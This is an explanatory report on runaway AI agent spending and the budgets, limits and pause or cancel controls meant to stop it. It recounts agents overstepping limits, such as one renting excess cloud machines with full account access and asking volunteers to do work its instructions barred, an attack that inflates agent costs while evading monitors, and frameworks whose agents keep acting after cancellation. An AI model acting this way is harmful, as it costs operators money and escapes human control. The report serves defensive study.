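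This evidence comes from one firm's archive, and the firm has not published the sessions. People probably choose goal mode for their longest jobs, so some of the difference between the two groups would exist without any polling. The explanation of how the polling happens is better supported, because Relux Works links it to Codex's public source code. That explanation applies to version 0.154, and OpenAI could fix the polling by offering the pause tool to every model.

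Some evidence suggests that agents spend much of their time on slow programs. In a set of Codex sessions in the University of Washington's *SyFI TraceLab*, calls to programs that were already running took up 429.3 of the 598.6 hours of timed tool calls. These figures don't show how many tokens the waiting used, and an agent that makes one call and waits an hour for the answer uses very few.

### What a catalogue of overruns can show

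*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed incidents from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overspent, drawn from 21 open-source projects including LangChain, AutoGPT and CrewAI. Each entry quotes a public GitHub report, and some give the amount lost. The catalogue is the paper's main result, but the paper also tests a budget that a program can't accidentally copy or spend twice.

Khan started with agent projects that had at least 1,000 GitHub stars, a measure of popularity, and that either offered a cost limit or had a report of excessive spending. Khan then searched their bug reports for terms such as "runaway", "infinite loop" and "budget". A language model narrowed down the first batch of results before Khan read them, and Khan searched for the second batch by hand. Of the 167 candidates in the final survey, 110 met the criteria: the 63 incidents, 28 gaps that maintainers acknowledged,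 14 feature requests and 5 borderline cases.

A second person then labelled the reports independently as fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainers' statements or feature requests. The two agreed on 89.4% of them. Some agreement would happen by chance, so Khan also reports Cohen's kappa, which is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score was 0.837, which is high on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance alone would produce. However, this score supports the four labels more than the count of 63. The two bug labels cover 82 of the 110 reports, and Khan separated the confirmed incidents from the rest in a further grouping that nobody can reproduce from the labels alone.

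Khan also sorted all 110 reports by mechanism. Retry loops were the most common, with 27 reports, followed by costs that the software failed to show or count properly, with 22. Growing contexts and growing stored data accounted for 13 reports each, missing budget controls for 12, and delegation to several agents for 11. Six reports involved settings that the software silently ignored, and six involved images or other media. The second rater agreed with Khan much less on these categories (κ = 0.44), partly because they overlap. For instance, a retry loop also makes the context grow, so the exact counts mean little.

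In some of the reports, a feature meant to save money wasted it. Both reports about Claude Code describe the agent getting stuck in a loop of context compression, and one user spent $235 in four days. In Mastra, another toolkit, a component that monitors the agent's work sent up to two million tokens to a model in a single call. A user of the search tool Danswer reported the largest loss in the catalogue, about $2,150.

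Khan found no case where the software stopped an overrun before it cost a user money. Such cases are likely to be missing, though, because people rarely file a bug report when a limit works.

Because of the same selection problem, the catalogue can't show how common overruns are. Khan looked for projects with budget problems, and there is no count of the runs that went well. The reports rose from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but the number of people using agents rose too. Khan also checked 20 popular agent projects without choosing them for budget problems, and found relevant reports in 12. This doesn't give a rate either, since a project with one overrun in ten million runs counts the same as a project with one in ten. The catalogue does establish that the same kinds of fault keep appearing in software by different developers.

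### An accounting agent that kept retrying

The most expensive runaway run in Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google's security business, cost about $50,000. Pogorelec (2026) covered the report for the news site Help Net Security in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026) retells the case in more detail in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*.

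An unnamed global financial-services company used an agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounts and let it read and change the billing databases directly. The agent came across a corrupted null value (a damaged entry in a field that should have been empty), and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the entry instead of reporting the problem. It made more than 15,000 expensive calls to other software in under an hour and disrupted live transactions. According to Churchill, no attacker was involved.

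The figures imply more than 250 calls a minute, at an average of up to $3.33 each. At $5 per million input tokens, $3.33 would buy about 667,000 of them. An agent that waits for each reply could hardly make four calls of that size every second, so probably either the agent made many calls at once or many of the charges were for something other than model calls. The published details don't show which.

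The run cost at least $833 a minute, too fast for a person to do much about it. If the shop's agent spent money at that rate, the 17.5 minutes its engineer needed to notice and stop a stuck run would cost about $14,600 instead of $35. A limit of three attempts at formatting the record would have ended the company's loop within seconds, leaving one damaged entry for an accountant to look at.

### An agent that rented too many machines

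In May 2026 an agent ran up a cloud bill of $6,531.30 while trying to scan DN42, a network that hobbyists use to practise running internet infrastructure. Lan Tian (2026) documented the case from the perspective of the network's volunteers in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*.

On 9 May the agent posted a request on the site where DN42 keeps its registrations. It introduced itself as a "friendly AI agent" whose user wanted an index of the network, and it asked an administrator to do the registration because its instructions prevented it from writing code there. It added that its key for Amazon's cloud would expire the following week. The volunteers told it to read the guide and closed the request.

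The agent had full access to its operator's AWS account. For the scan, it chose five large machines with 48 virtual processors each, and load balancers, which spread traffic between machines. Its goal was to scan "at 20 Gbps with redundancy and fail-over capacity", according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026). Members of the community estimated that a $5-a-month server would have been enough.

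The agent then repeatedly submitted its template, the file that tells AWS which machines to create. Each submission created another set of machines. The operator found out about a day later, when AWS charged their card. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

Some of the volunteers deliberately made things worse. Lan Tian describes attempts to waste the agent's network traffic and feed it useless text. The volunteers also had it work out how long it would take to scan the 2^120 addresses in the block that DN42 uses, which is about 10^21 years at 30 million addresses a second. Their interference makes it hard to say how much the agent would have spent if everyone had ignored it, but the choice of machines and the repeated template were the agent's own mistakes.

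The repeated template is the same fault as the shop's duplicate emails, and an idempotency key would have helped here too. If every submission had carried the same key, AWS could have recognised that it had already created the machines. The operator concluded instead that "next time a better agent is needed".

### Costs outside the token bill

Stopping a run ends its token charges, but any cloud machines it rented keep costing money until someone turns them off. If the DN42 operator had killed the agent and left its machines running, the charges would have continued. Whoever stops a run therefore also needs a list of what it has rented. InfoQ suggests giving each agent its own cloud account, which would make that list easy to produce.

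Runaway runs can also use up an allowance that other work depends on. Relux Works used up the weekly limit on its $200 subscription fifteen times over the summer, typically 23 hours into the week. The company paid no extra for those tokens, but it had no allowance left for the other six days. OpenAI doesn't publish how it converts tokens into a share of the limit, so the company can't tell how much of each week's allowance went on polling. Providers also limit requests per minute. If the shop's agent shares an account with the chatbot that answers customers, an agent stuck in a loop could leave the chatbot unable to reply.

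Disrupted services may cost more than either. Nobody has published what the interrupted transactions cost the financial company in Mandiant's case. If 200 customers an hour normally spend $40 each at the shop, an agent that takes the checkout offline for half an hour costs the shop up to $4,000 in sales, even if its tokens cost $5. Some of those customers will come back later, so the loss is probably lower.

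Someone also has to check what the agent did. If the shop's agent starts 121 investigations and each report takes five minutes to read, reading them all takes an engineer about ten hours. Even if the reports mostly repeat each other, the engineer has to read them to find that out. After a run that changed data, as the accounting agent could, people may have to compare thousands of records with a backup. Outsiders who had not asked for an agent, such as the DN42 volunteers, may also have to do this work.

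### Attacks that inflate the cost

An attacker can make an agent overspend. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, tested this on six models and two sets of tasks, using malicious tools that led agents through a great deal of unnecessary work before giving them the right result.

In one set of tasks, Mistral Large wrote an average of 57,255 tokens per task with malicious tools, 658 times the 87 it wrote with ordinary ones. The smallest increase for any model was about 65 times. Depending on the model and the tasks, the agents both did the unnecessary work and completed the task in 76% to 96% of cases, compared with success rates of 84% to 100% with ordinary tools. A user who checked only the answers would usually have noticed nothing wrong.

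The multiples are so large partly because the original tasks were tiny. At an illustrative $25 per million output tokens, the cost of the task with the largest increase would rise from $0.002 to $1.43. That is little money for a single run, but a company that runs 1,000 such tasks a day would pay about $1,430 a day instead of $2.

The attack can also slow other people's work on the same hardware. In tests, normal tasks ran at about half their usual speed. Energy use rose by a factor of 100 to 560.

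Monitors that looked for unsafe behaviour flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, since each piece of extra work looked like a normal part of the task. Limits on tokens and tool calls reduced the cost but didn't detect the attack, which used up most of what the limits allowed. Zhou and colleagues ran the tests in a simulator, using simple tasks that needed one tool each and models older than those in use in late 2026. Real products may resist the attack better, or may be more exposed because they use more tools.

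A stolen access key can cost as much as a runaway agent. InfoQ describes a three-person agency whose AWS bill was normally $10 to $15 a month. Attackers took an access key from one of its machines and used it to run Anthropic's Claude models, which cost the agency $14,000 in a day. Stopping the agency's own programs would not have helped, because the requests came from the attackers, so the agency had to cancel the key.

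### Heavy spending on purpose

A large bill doesn't show that a run was out of control. gu-log's *OpenAI Researcher Spends $10K/Month on Codex* (2026) describes Karel, a researcher who spends about $10,000 a month on Codex and has used it to generate more than 700 hypotheses. The article retells one person's account and doesn't show what other OpenAI researchers spend. Karel's monthly bill is 20 times what Albergotti paid for two weeks of repeated work on a Mac Mini, but only Albergotti's run was a runaway.

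The two cases differ in what the user intended. Karel expected the cost and judged the results to be worth it. In the 826-task run, the user had asked the agent to check a product's interface and did not expect the $78,000 cost that Cross reports. Neither the number of tokens nor the number of agents distinguishes the two cases.

Close supervision doesn't distinguish them either. Karel has Codex write notes for its own later use and has never read them. Leaving them unread is reasonable, since the notes help new sessions avoid repeating earlier mistakes, but Karel might not notice if they misled the agent. Counting hypotheses would not reveal this, because an agent can produce 700 bad ones as easily as 700 good ones. The cost per hypothesis that survives testing would be a better measure, but it can't be calculated until someone has done the tests.

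Deliberate and runaway spending can also occur in the same run. The developers at Relux Works meant to give their agents long, expensive jobs and probably would not have objected to a large bill for finished work, but they did not mean to pay for an agent to check every few seconds whether another agent was done. A limit on total spending would not have distinguished between the two. A $100 limit would have saved Albergotti about $400, but it would stop Karel's work, which costs $10,000 a month, in less than eight hours.

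## From spending alerts to budgets that halt a run

A $100 limit saves money only if something blocks the next call once the $100 is spent. Many settings that look like limits don't do this.

### Alerts, refills and hard limits

An alert sends a message when spending reaches a chosen amount, but the run continues. An automatic refill charges the user's card when a prepaid balance runs low, which also lets the run continue. A hard limit makes the next call fail, so it is the only one of the three that limits spending when nobody is awake to respond.

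Prepaid credit is a hard limit by default because calls fail once the balance reaches zero, but automatic refills remove that limit. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, reports that Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, found on a usage dashboard that a weekend of coding had cost $1,000. His token wallet automatically added $1,000 whenever it ran out. Many of Maxio's staff have to ask for approval when they hit a limit, but Jenkins had no such "governors". Albergotti's refills were only $5 each, but they didn't limit the total either, because smaller refills simply happened more often.

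The forum user whose Codex session wrote scripts that called OpenAI's paid API had taken more precautions. According to *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, the user's organisation had a $600 monthly spend limit, alerts at 80% and 100%, and a $600 monthly cap on automatic recharges, but the July bill was $812.47. About $453 of that was spent on 19 July, when the scripts used 62.2 million tokens and set off three recharges totalling $329.25.

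The user found the charges on the billing dashboard, because Codex's own request log didn't cover separate programs such as these scripts. It is unclear whether the scripts came before or after the subscription limit was reached. The user says they came after, but the quoted script excerpts are from early in the session's log and the limit message is from its last few lines.

The $600 figure was probably only an alert, because OpenAI's *Changelog* dates hard spend limits to 22 July, three days after the burst. OpenAI had offered something similar before. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI*, quotes the text beside an earlier monthly cap for projects, which said that requests above it "will be rejected". Users later complained in *Monthly Budget Limit Silently removed* that the organisation's cap had become an alert without notice. Another user, in *Project limits not being respected*, set a project's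 budget to $1 and went past it. The user got a warning email, but the calls kept working. OpenAI's budget settings have worked differently at different times, and the only sure way to find out whether one stops calls is to set a low budget and exceed it.

A hard limit of $600 would have saved the $812 user at most $212. It would also have stopped the user's app, which used the same key, until August or until someone raised the limit.

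### What the providers' limits enforce now

Under the current rules in OpenAI's *Spend limits*, a customer can set a monthly limit for an organisation or a single project, but it blocks requests only if the customer switches on "Enforce a hard limit". Once spending reaches a hard limit, requests fail with error 429 until the next month, unless someone raises or removes the limit. Spending can still go slightly over because the block takes time to spread through OpenAI's systems.

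OpenAI returns a 429 error both when a program reaches a spend limit and when it sends requests too quickly. Waiting and trying again is the right response to the second, but a program that treats every 429 this way will keep retrying against a spend limit that may not reset for weeks. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* lists separate codes for a spend limit, an exhausted prepaid balance and a usage limit assigned by OpenAI, and warns that retrying won't restore access. The shop's program should read the code and stop the run if it is one of these three.

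Anthropic's *Set Spend Limit* describes monthly limits for organisations and workspaces that use its developer console. On Claude's paid plans, Anthropic says, extra usage continues until the customer reaches a monthly limit or, if automatic refills are off, until the credit runs out. Anthropic also has a newer control for single runs, and *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) shows how to use it to cap one session of the company's Managed Agents service, counting the tokens of every thread. Codex can also limit an agent and its subagents together, using a shared ledger that *Codex CLI Rollout Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes.

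| Limit | What it covers | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI spend alert | An organisation or project, per month | OpenAI sends a notification |
| OpenAI hard spend limit | An organisation or project, per month | API requests fail |
| Claude usage credits | A paid plan's extra usage, per month | Extra usage stops |
| Managed Agents budget | One session | The session pauses |
| Codex token budget | One agent and its subagents | Codex aborts the current turn |

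According to Khan, Amazon's cloud can automatically revoke access when an account crosses a spending threshold. Khan also lists account-level quotas at Google and Microsoft.

Alerts remain useful alongside a hard limit if spending is slow enough for someone to act on them. In Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for the workplace chat program Slack, warnings appear at 75% and 90% of the monthly limit. An agent that spends $10 a day would take 25 days to go from 75% to 100% of a $1,000 limit, while one spending as fast as the accounting agent in Mandiant's report would take 18 seconds. Anthropic's *Set spend limit*, which describes these warnings, also advises new customers to start with an amount they are comfortable with, because Anthropic has no published guidance on the cost of a task.

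### How a hard budget works

A program can enforce a budget more strictly by setting money aside before each call:

1. Estimate the most that the next call could cost, using the length of the context, the longest reply allowed and the provider's prices.
2. If the balance covers that amount, subtract it as a reservation. If not, refuse the call before sending anything.
3. Make the call.
4. Return the difference between the reservation and the actual cost to the balance.

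Suppose the shop's agent has $0.60 left. Its next call sends 40,000 tokens of context and allows a reply of up to 8,000. At illustrative prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the call could cost $0.20 + $0.20 = $0.40. The program reserves $0.40, which leaves $0.20. The reply turns out to be 1,000 tokens, so the call costs $0.225 and the program returns $0.175, bringing the balance to $0.375. By the next step the context has grown to 42,000 tokens and the call could cost $0.41, so the program blocks it.

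Throughout the run,

spent + reserved + balance = budget

The program never lets the balance fall below zero, so total spending can't exceed the budget as long as no call costs more than its reservation. If a call fails, Khan's version keeps the whole reservation, since the provider may have charged for the call anyway.

Many existing tools check spending too late or limit something else. Khan tested five of them by running a retry loop 30 times in each with a two-cent budget, and every run went over. Three of the five (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) limited steps or turns, which are a poor measure of spending. In a similar test with a budget of about half a cent, spending under such limits reached as much as 1,395% of the budget. The other two tools tracked spending but checked it after each call, so they allowed one call too many.

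Khan's reservation system never went over budget in the same test. The 30 repeats are weak evidence, because Khan had turned off the randomness in the model's replies and the runs were nearly identical. In a better test of 160 runs with varying amounts of randomness, the system never overspent or wrongly refused a call.

None of this needs elaborate software for a single agent. A four-line Python counter that used the same cost estimates also stayed within budget in all 30 trials.

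### Two subagents and one balance

The simple counter can fail when several agents share it. Suppose the shop's investigation has $1 left, and runs 19 and 20 are each about to make a call that could cost 70 cents.

1. Run 19 reads the balance, which is $1, and decides that it can afford the call.
2. Run 20 reads the balance, which is still $1, and decides the same.
3. Run 19 makes its call and subtracts 70 cents.
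4. Run 20 makes its call and subtracts 70 cents.

They have now spent $1.40. The cause is a gap between the check and the update, the same fault that can let two workers resume the same run. The gap can be long here because a model call often takes several seconds and the program works on other agents while it waits.

The remedy is the same too, a single atomic command, which has to come before the call:

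`UPDATE budgets SET cents = cents - 70 WHERE run = 17 AND cents >= 70`

Run 19's command leaves 30 cents. Run 20's command changes nothing because it needs 70 cents, so run 20 has to wait. If run 19's call costs only 25 cents, the program returns 45 cents, and run 20 can then reserve 70 of the 75 cents available.

Khan tested this race with three subagents that shared a budget of 60 units, each unit worth a thousandth of a cent. Each made one real call to Claude Haiku 4.5, and each call cost 23 units. In the unsynchronised Python version, all three checked the balance before any of them recorded its spending, so together they spent 69 units. This happened in all 30 trials.

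Three disciplined designs never exceeded the budget. Two, which Khan wrote in Python and Rust, used a lock that lets only one subagent at a time check the budget and reserve units. Each subagent had to reserve 31 units, so only one of the three could make its call. The third design divided the budget among the subagents in advance. With 60 units, each got 20, which was too little for any to start. With 100 units, each got 33, and all three finished, using 69 units in total.

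Khan chose a budget that three calls were certain to exceed if they all went ahead, so the 30 out of 30 result doesn't estimate how often real projects overspend. With a budget of 100 units, the same faulty code would not have overspent, so a developer who tests with a large budget may never notice the fault. If n subagents all read the same balance just before it runs out, they can overspend by up to n − 1 calls. For example, 20 subagents making 70-cent calls can overspend by up to $13.30.

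Rust can catch this mistake before the program runs. Each value can have only one owner at a time, so a program that passes the same budget to two subagents doesn't compile. This protects developers who forget the lock, though none of the 21 projects in Khan's catalogue is written in Rust.

Subagents can share a budget or each get a part of it. When four subagents shared five cents in another of Khan's tests, one made 11 calls and another made 2. In the shop, a subagent that keeps reading database logs could use up the money that another needs to check the card processor. Dividing the money prevents that, but a subagent that finishes early may leave its share unused while another runs out. The shop could divide most of the budget and keep the rest in a common pool.

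### When the estimate or the usage report is wrong

A reservation has to cover the worst case, so it usually sets aside too much. Over 5,190 calls, Khan's default estimator reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5 times. An estimator that adjusted to earlier calls lowered the median to 2.1. Counting the tokens exactly brought the median close to 1, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

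Reserving too much can end a run early. In a test with 40 small tasks and a budget of five cents, the program completed 22 tasks, refused 18 and spent 4.04 cents. The remaining 0.96 cents would have paid for about five more tasks of average cost, but the program had to reserve about a cent for each task. Developers can reduce the problem by allowing only short replies, but this may cut off a long reply the agent needs.

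Reserving too little is worse, because the budget is then no longer a guarantee. Khan warns that this can happen with reasoning models, which produce hidden text before they answer. According to the paper, providers bill for this text, it can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible reply, and the usual limit on reply length doesn't restrict it. Khan recommends using the provider's own controls on reasoning first, and reserving a separate amount for it.

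The last step also relies on the provider to report how many tokens a call used, and that figure can be missing or wrong. Khan cites four bug reports from the toolkit Pydantic AI, and notes that when a program cancels a reply partway through, the final usage figure may never arrive.

Khan simulated a provider that under-reported usage. When it reported half the true usage, 666 of 1,000 sessions went over budget, by an average of 13.9%. When it reported a fifth, every session went over, by an average of 138%. Checking the actual bill after every three calls cut the average overrun to 23%. Never returning the difference after a call removes the need for a report but makes the budget run out much sooner. A reasonable compromise is to return the difference only when the report is complete.

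### In the agent's code, at a gateway or at the provider

A budget in the agent's own code can track a single run or subagent and block a call before it reaches the provider. But it only covers calls that pass through that code, so the $812 user's scripts would have bypassed even a perfect reservation system inside Codex.

A gateway is a server that passes requests on to the model's provider. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes one that lets a company limit each developer's daily, weekly or monthly spending. Before each request, the gateway checks a database for the developer's limits and spending so far. If the developer is over any limit, the gateway rejects the request with a do-not-retry header. It adds each request's cost only after the response, so several requests sent at once can all pass the check, as in the race between subagents. It also charges an estimate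 for replies that a program cancels early, so an agent can't avoid the limit by cancelling every call just before it ends.

This gateway applies a group's limit to each member separately, so a $500 limit on a group of 50 developers allows $25,000 in total. If the database doesn't answer within two seconds, the gateway fails open by default, meaning it lets requests through so that a database fault doesn't stop everyone's work. The company can instead set it to fail closed, which rejects requests whenever the gateway can't check the limit. If the shop's agent is stuck in a loop when the database fails, only failing closed will stop it, but that would also block an agent trying to repair the database.

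A limit set at the provider covers every call on the account, whichever program makes it. But it usually can't distinguish one run from another, and it covers only that provider. The $812 user's scripts could use Google's models as well as OpenAI's, and Google billed the user for some of the work.

Khan recommends using both, with a budget for each agent and the provider's limit as an overall cap. The shop might set a budget of $10 per investigation in the agent's code and a limit of $300 a month at the provider, on a project and key that nothing else uses.

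### Circuit breakers

Anthropic calls its gateway's limits a "circuit breaker", after the switch that cuts off electricity when too much current flows. In software, the term usually refers to a program that blocks calls to a service that has failed several times in a row. After a wait, the program lets one trial call through. If the call succeeds, normal traffic resumes. If it fails, the block continues.

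A breaker can also respond to the rate of spending. The user who spent $812 spent about $453 of it on 19 July and averaged $12 a day over the other 30 days. A $50 daily limit would have saved about $400, nearly twice as much as a $600 monthly limit, and the app would have been working again the next day. One of the users who complained about the loss of OpenAI's monthly cap had asked for daily limits because an intruder can spend hundreds of dollars before anyone reads an email.

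The automatic trial call works well for a broken service, because a failure shows up at once. It works less well for a spending limit, because a stuck run's first call after the block ends will look normal. If a daily limit resets at midnight, the run can spend another $50 every day. Someone should look at the run that tripped a spending breaker before the breaker closes again and lets calls through.

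### The case for letting agents run

People who get the most out of agents often argue for fewer interruptions. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that built a product of about a million lines of code in five months without writing any by hand. Single Codex runs regularly lasted "upwards of six hours (often while the humans are sleeping)". The team also merged new code with few checks that could delay it, because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive".

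In *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, also from OpenAI, Choi (2026) describes letting an agent build a design tool from an empty folder. The agent ran for about 25 hours without interruption, used about 13 million tokens and produced about 30,000 lines of code. Choi calls this approach "less babysitting, more delegation with guardrails".

Both accounts come from the company that sells Codex, and neither compares long runs with the same work done in shorter ones. Still, they show that some useful runs would fail under ordinary limits. At $5 per million tokens, before any discount for caching, Choi's run would have cost about $65, so a $50 budget would have stopped it before it finished.

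Both projects also had plenty of other checks. Choi's agent had to test its work at each milestone and fix any failure before continuing, so it was unlikely to spend 25 hours building on an early mistake. Lopopolo says the team's approach would be irresponsible where agents produced less work. The approach also depends on being able to undo mistakes, which is usually easy with code but impossible with the shop's emails. A long time limit with strict approval for side effects would suit the shop better than a short limit on everything.

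### What a limit costs in lost results

*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on what agents lose when a budget stops them. The agents had three tasks, each with millions of items to process, such as product listings from which to extract details. An agent had ten hours and five million tokens, far too few to have a model read every item, so it had to build a more efficient tool, such as a small model or an ordinary program, to process the whole set. Output tokens counted double towards the budget, and cached input tokens counted a tenth.

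Ten models attempted each task twice, making 60 runs. The budget stopped 21 of them, and eight of those had not delivered the required file of answers. All the agents could check their remaining budget at any time, and their instructions said that the run would end at the limit. In one run, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol wrote that it needed to watch the budget. It then started a script that sent thousands of items to the model one after another, and soon used up the budget.

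The researchers repeated the 21 stopped runs without enforcing the limit, but still told the agents the budget. Some results improved a lot. Anthropic's Opus 5 raised its average score on detecting AI-written text from 0.713 to 0.929, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT 5.6 Sol went from 0.500 to 0.800 on the same task and more than doubled its score on extracting product details.

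In the original experiment, 48 of the 60 runs scored clearly below what the same model achieved when it answered the items one at a time. After reruns replaced the stopped runs, 47 still did. So the budget explains some of the worst results but very few of the shortfalls.

Many agents did badly with plenty of budget left. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened a file of millions of items, saw the first 49 and ignored a message that the display had cut off the rest. It answered those 49 and declared the task complete with about 4.95 million of its five million tokens unused, so a larger budget would not have helped.

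The reruns started from the beginning, so some of the change in scores is luck, and each average covers only two runs. The tasks were also unusual in rewarding a lot of work at the start. An agent halfway through building a classifier has no result to report, whereas the shop's agent could report after ten minutes that the card processor is working normally. Even so, the eight runs without a file suggest a simple precaution, which is to have the agent save a rough answer early and then improve it. An agent stopped by a limit would then lose only the improvements.

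### End, pause or wind up

When a run reaches its limit, the system can end it, pause it for a person or let it finish with a partial result.

Ending the run is simplest, and makes sense when a partial result is useless or the agent is probably stuck. In other cases it wastes the money already spent, which pausing avoids. A Managed Agents session pauses with the reason "budget_reached", and the developer can then raise, lower or remove the limit. This works well during office hours, but at two in the morning the shop's investigation would wait until somebody woke up, with the checkout still broken and any rented machines still costing money.

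Pausing also depends on the person considering whether the run should continue. If the engineer approves another $10 every time without reading anything, the limit no longer controls spending. Another user in the $812 discussion suggested that an approval should cover a fixed amount for the task, so that people don't see the same warning repeatedly. The request should also show what the agent accomplished with the last $10.

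Winding up means the agent stops looking for new information and reports what it has found. Some systems tell the model about its budget so that it can plan for this. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a running countdown that the model sees as it works, though the budget is advisory. According to Vaughan, Codex adds reminders to the model's context when usage crosses set thresholds, and sends only the latest figure if a single call crosses several. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* explains that Codex's goal mode can end when the goal is met, when the user pauses or clears it, or when the run reaches a budget limit. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, found that Codex adds a special prompt at the end of a turn when the budget limit is reached.

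The eight runs that delivered nothing show that it isn't enough to tell a model its budget. The program should hold back enough money for a final report and refuse other calls once only that amount remains. The amount has to grow during the run, because the model has to reread the whole context to write the report. At the prices used above, the shop's agent needs $0.60 to write a 4,000-token report with a context of 100,000 tokens, and $2.10 with a context of 400,000.

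A budget can also run out at a dangerous moment. Suppose the shop's agent stops the payment service in one step and plans to start it again in the next. If the budget runs out between the two steps, the program blocks the next model call, the agent never sends the restart command, and the checkout stays offline. The shop can avoid this by giving the agent a single tool that stops and restarts the service without a model call in between. For a longer repair, the program can reserve the cost of every step before it allows the first.

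## July 2026: a test of whether pause and cancel prevent actions

The shop can make its agent ask permission before it restarts the payment service, and an engineer can cancel a run that has gone wrong. These controls are useful only if the restart waits for an answer and the cancelled run stops acting. Sajjad Khan tested this for six widely used agent-building frameworks in the July 2026 paper *Stop Means Stop*. Each framework let through at least one action that a user would expect the control to prevent.

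### Four promises and a test without a model

Khan argues that the names of the controls imply four promises:

1. While a run waits for approval, it takes no action that needs approval.
2. If a person rejects an action, it never happens.
3. Resuming a run does not repeat an action it has already taken.
4. Once the system reports a run as cancelled or out of time, the run takes no further action.

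The promises cover only side effects. A cancelled agent breaks the fourth promise if it sends an email, but not if it keeps reading logs, though that wastes money.

Each test is a small program that runs the real framework with a script making the choices a language model would normally make, so the program behaves the same way every time and any failure comes from the framework. The tests vary one control at a time and record every action in a log. Khan defined beforehand what counted as a violation, such as an action logged after the caller has learned of the cancellation. Every result was the same in at least three separate environments.

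Five of the frameworks are for Python: LangGraph (version 1.2.7), LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI (1.15.1). The sixth, LangGraph.js (1.4.7), is the JavaScript version of LangGraph.

| Framework | Acts during an approval pause? | Repeats an action on resume? | Acts after a cancel? | Acts after a timeout? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes |
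| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | No |
| CrewAI | No approval step to test | Not tested | Yes | Yes, but reports the timeout only afterwards |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

CrewAI's human review asks for feedback after a tool has run, so it can't prevent an action. Khan therefore did not count it as a failure.

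### An email sent while a restart waits

Suppose the shop's model outputs two requests in one step, one to restart the payment service, which needs approval, and one to email 400 customers that the checkout works again. The framework runs the requests as parallel branches, so the second branch sends the email while the first waits for the engineer's approval. The engineer rejects the restart because a colleague is repairing the database, but the customers have already received the email.

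This breaks the first promise if the shop considers the email an action that needs approval. It breaks the second too, because the engineer's "no" comes too late to stop the email.

In LangGraph, the email goes out before the engineer sees the approval request because the framework runs a graph in rounds and starts every part that is ready in the same round. A request for approval stops the graph only at the end of the round, after the other parts have finished, so no one could answer quickly enough to stop the email. In a demonstration, a real web request arrived 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection.

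Khan also generated 1,000 random workflows, each with one approval step, and ran them in LangGraph. All 577 actions in the same round as the approval ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions in later rounds ran during the pause, nor did the 363 actions that came after the approval on its own branch.

LangGraph's approval holds back the action directly behind it, but not work running in parallel. The shop could protect its customers by making the email wait for the restart, which is the right order anyway, or by requiring a separate approval for the email. Separate approvals have also had problems. LangGraph's developers have an open request to fix a case in which one part of a graph includes two questions, and answering the first makes that part run again.

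### An action that happens twice

Suppose one part of the shop's program emails the head of operations to say that a restart is coming, then asks the engineer to approve it. When the engineer says yes, LangGraph runs that part again from its beginning, so the head of operations gets a second email.

LangGraph does this by design and documents the behavior. The checkpoint records which parts of the graph have finished, so a part that stopped halfway to ask a question starts over. In the 1,000 random workflows, LangGraph reran the part with the approval every time, but never repeated an action from a part that had finished. Developers can avoid the second email by sending the email in a separate part, before the one that asks the question, or by asking the question first.

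LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and OpenAI Agents SDK did not repeat the action, because they keep the results of completed work and reuse them when they resume.

Khan found a rarer fault in LangGraph that affects finished parts as well. LangChain describes LangGraph's "sync" setting as saving every change before the next step starts. Khan reports that LangGraph hands the results of a finished task and the next checkpoint to a shared group of threads without specifying which to save first. If the program crashes at the wrong moment, LangGraph may run the task again on one machine and not on another. Several other developers reproduced the fault, and by July there were three proposed fixes.

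### Actions that land after the run has ended

Suppose the engineer cancels the run just as its email tool contacts the mail server. The screen shows the run as cancelled, but the email still goes out a few seconds later.

This happens because many tools run in a worker thread, which runs alongside the rest of the program. *Parallel Nodes*, a discussion on LangChain's forum, explains that Python can cancel a thread's task before it starts but not afterwards. The framework stops waiting for the thread, but the thread keeps running. Tools written in Python's asynchronous style can stop sooner, because Python interrupts them the next time they wait for something. In Khan's tests, these tools stopped cleanly in three frameworks, but the same tools did not when run in worker threads. JavaScript has no equivalent way to interrupt work, so LangGraph.js failed even with asynchronous tools.

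An engineer can't tell from the cancel button which kind of tool is running. *Agentao* (2026) describes a newer framework with the same drawback, because it passes a cancellation on only to the tools that support it.

Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, reports the same fault outside the six frameworks, in Crewroom, Joshi's own program for running agents. When Joshi pressed Ctrl+C during a 30-second command, Crewroom immediately recorded the command as "aborted before completion", but in all three trials the command ran to the end and completed its side effect. Joshi also warns that if an approval request stays on the screen after a stop, clicking "Allow" can still run the action. The remedy is to withdraw open requests and to check for a stop before every tool call, since checking only once per step can let a call run after a stop.

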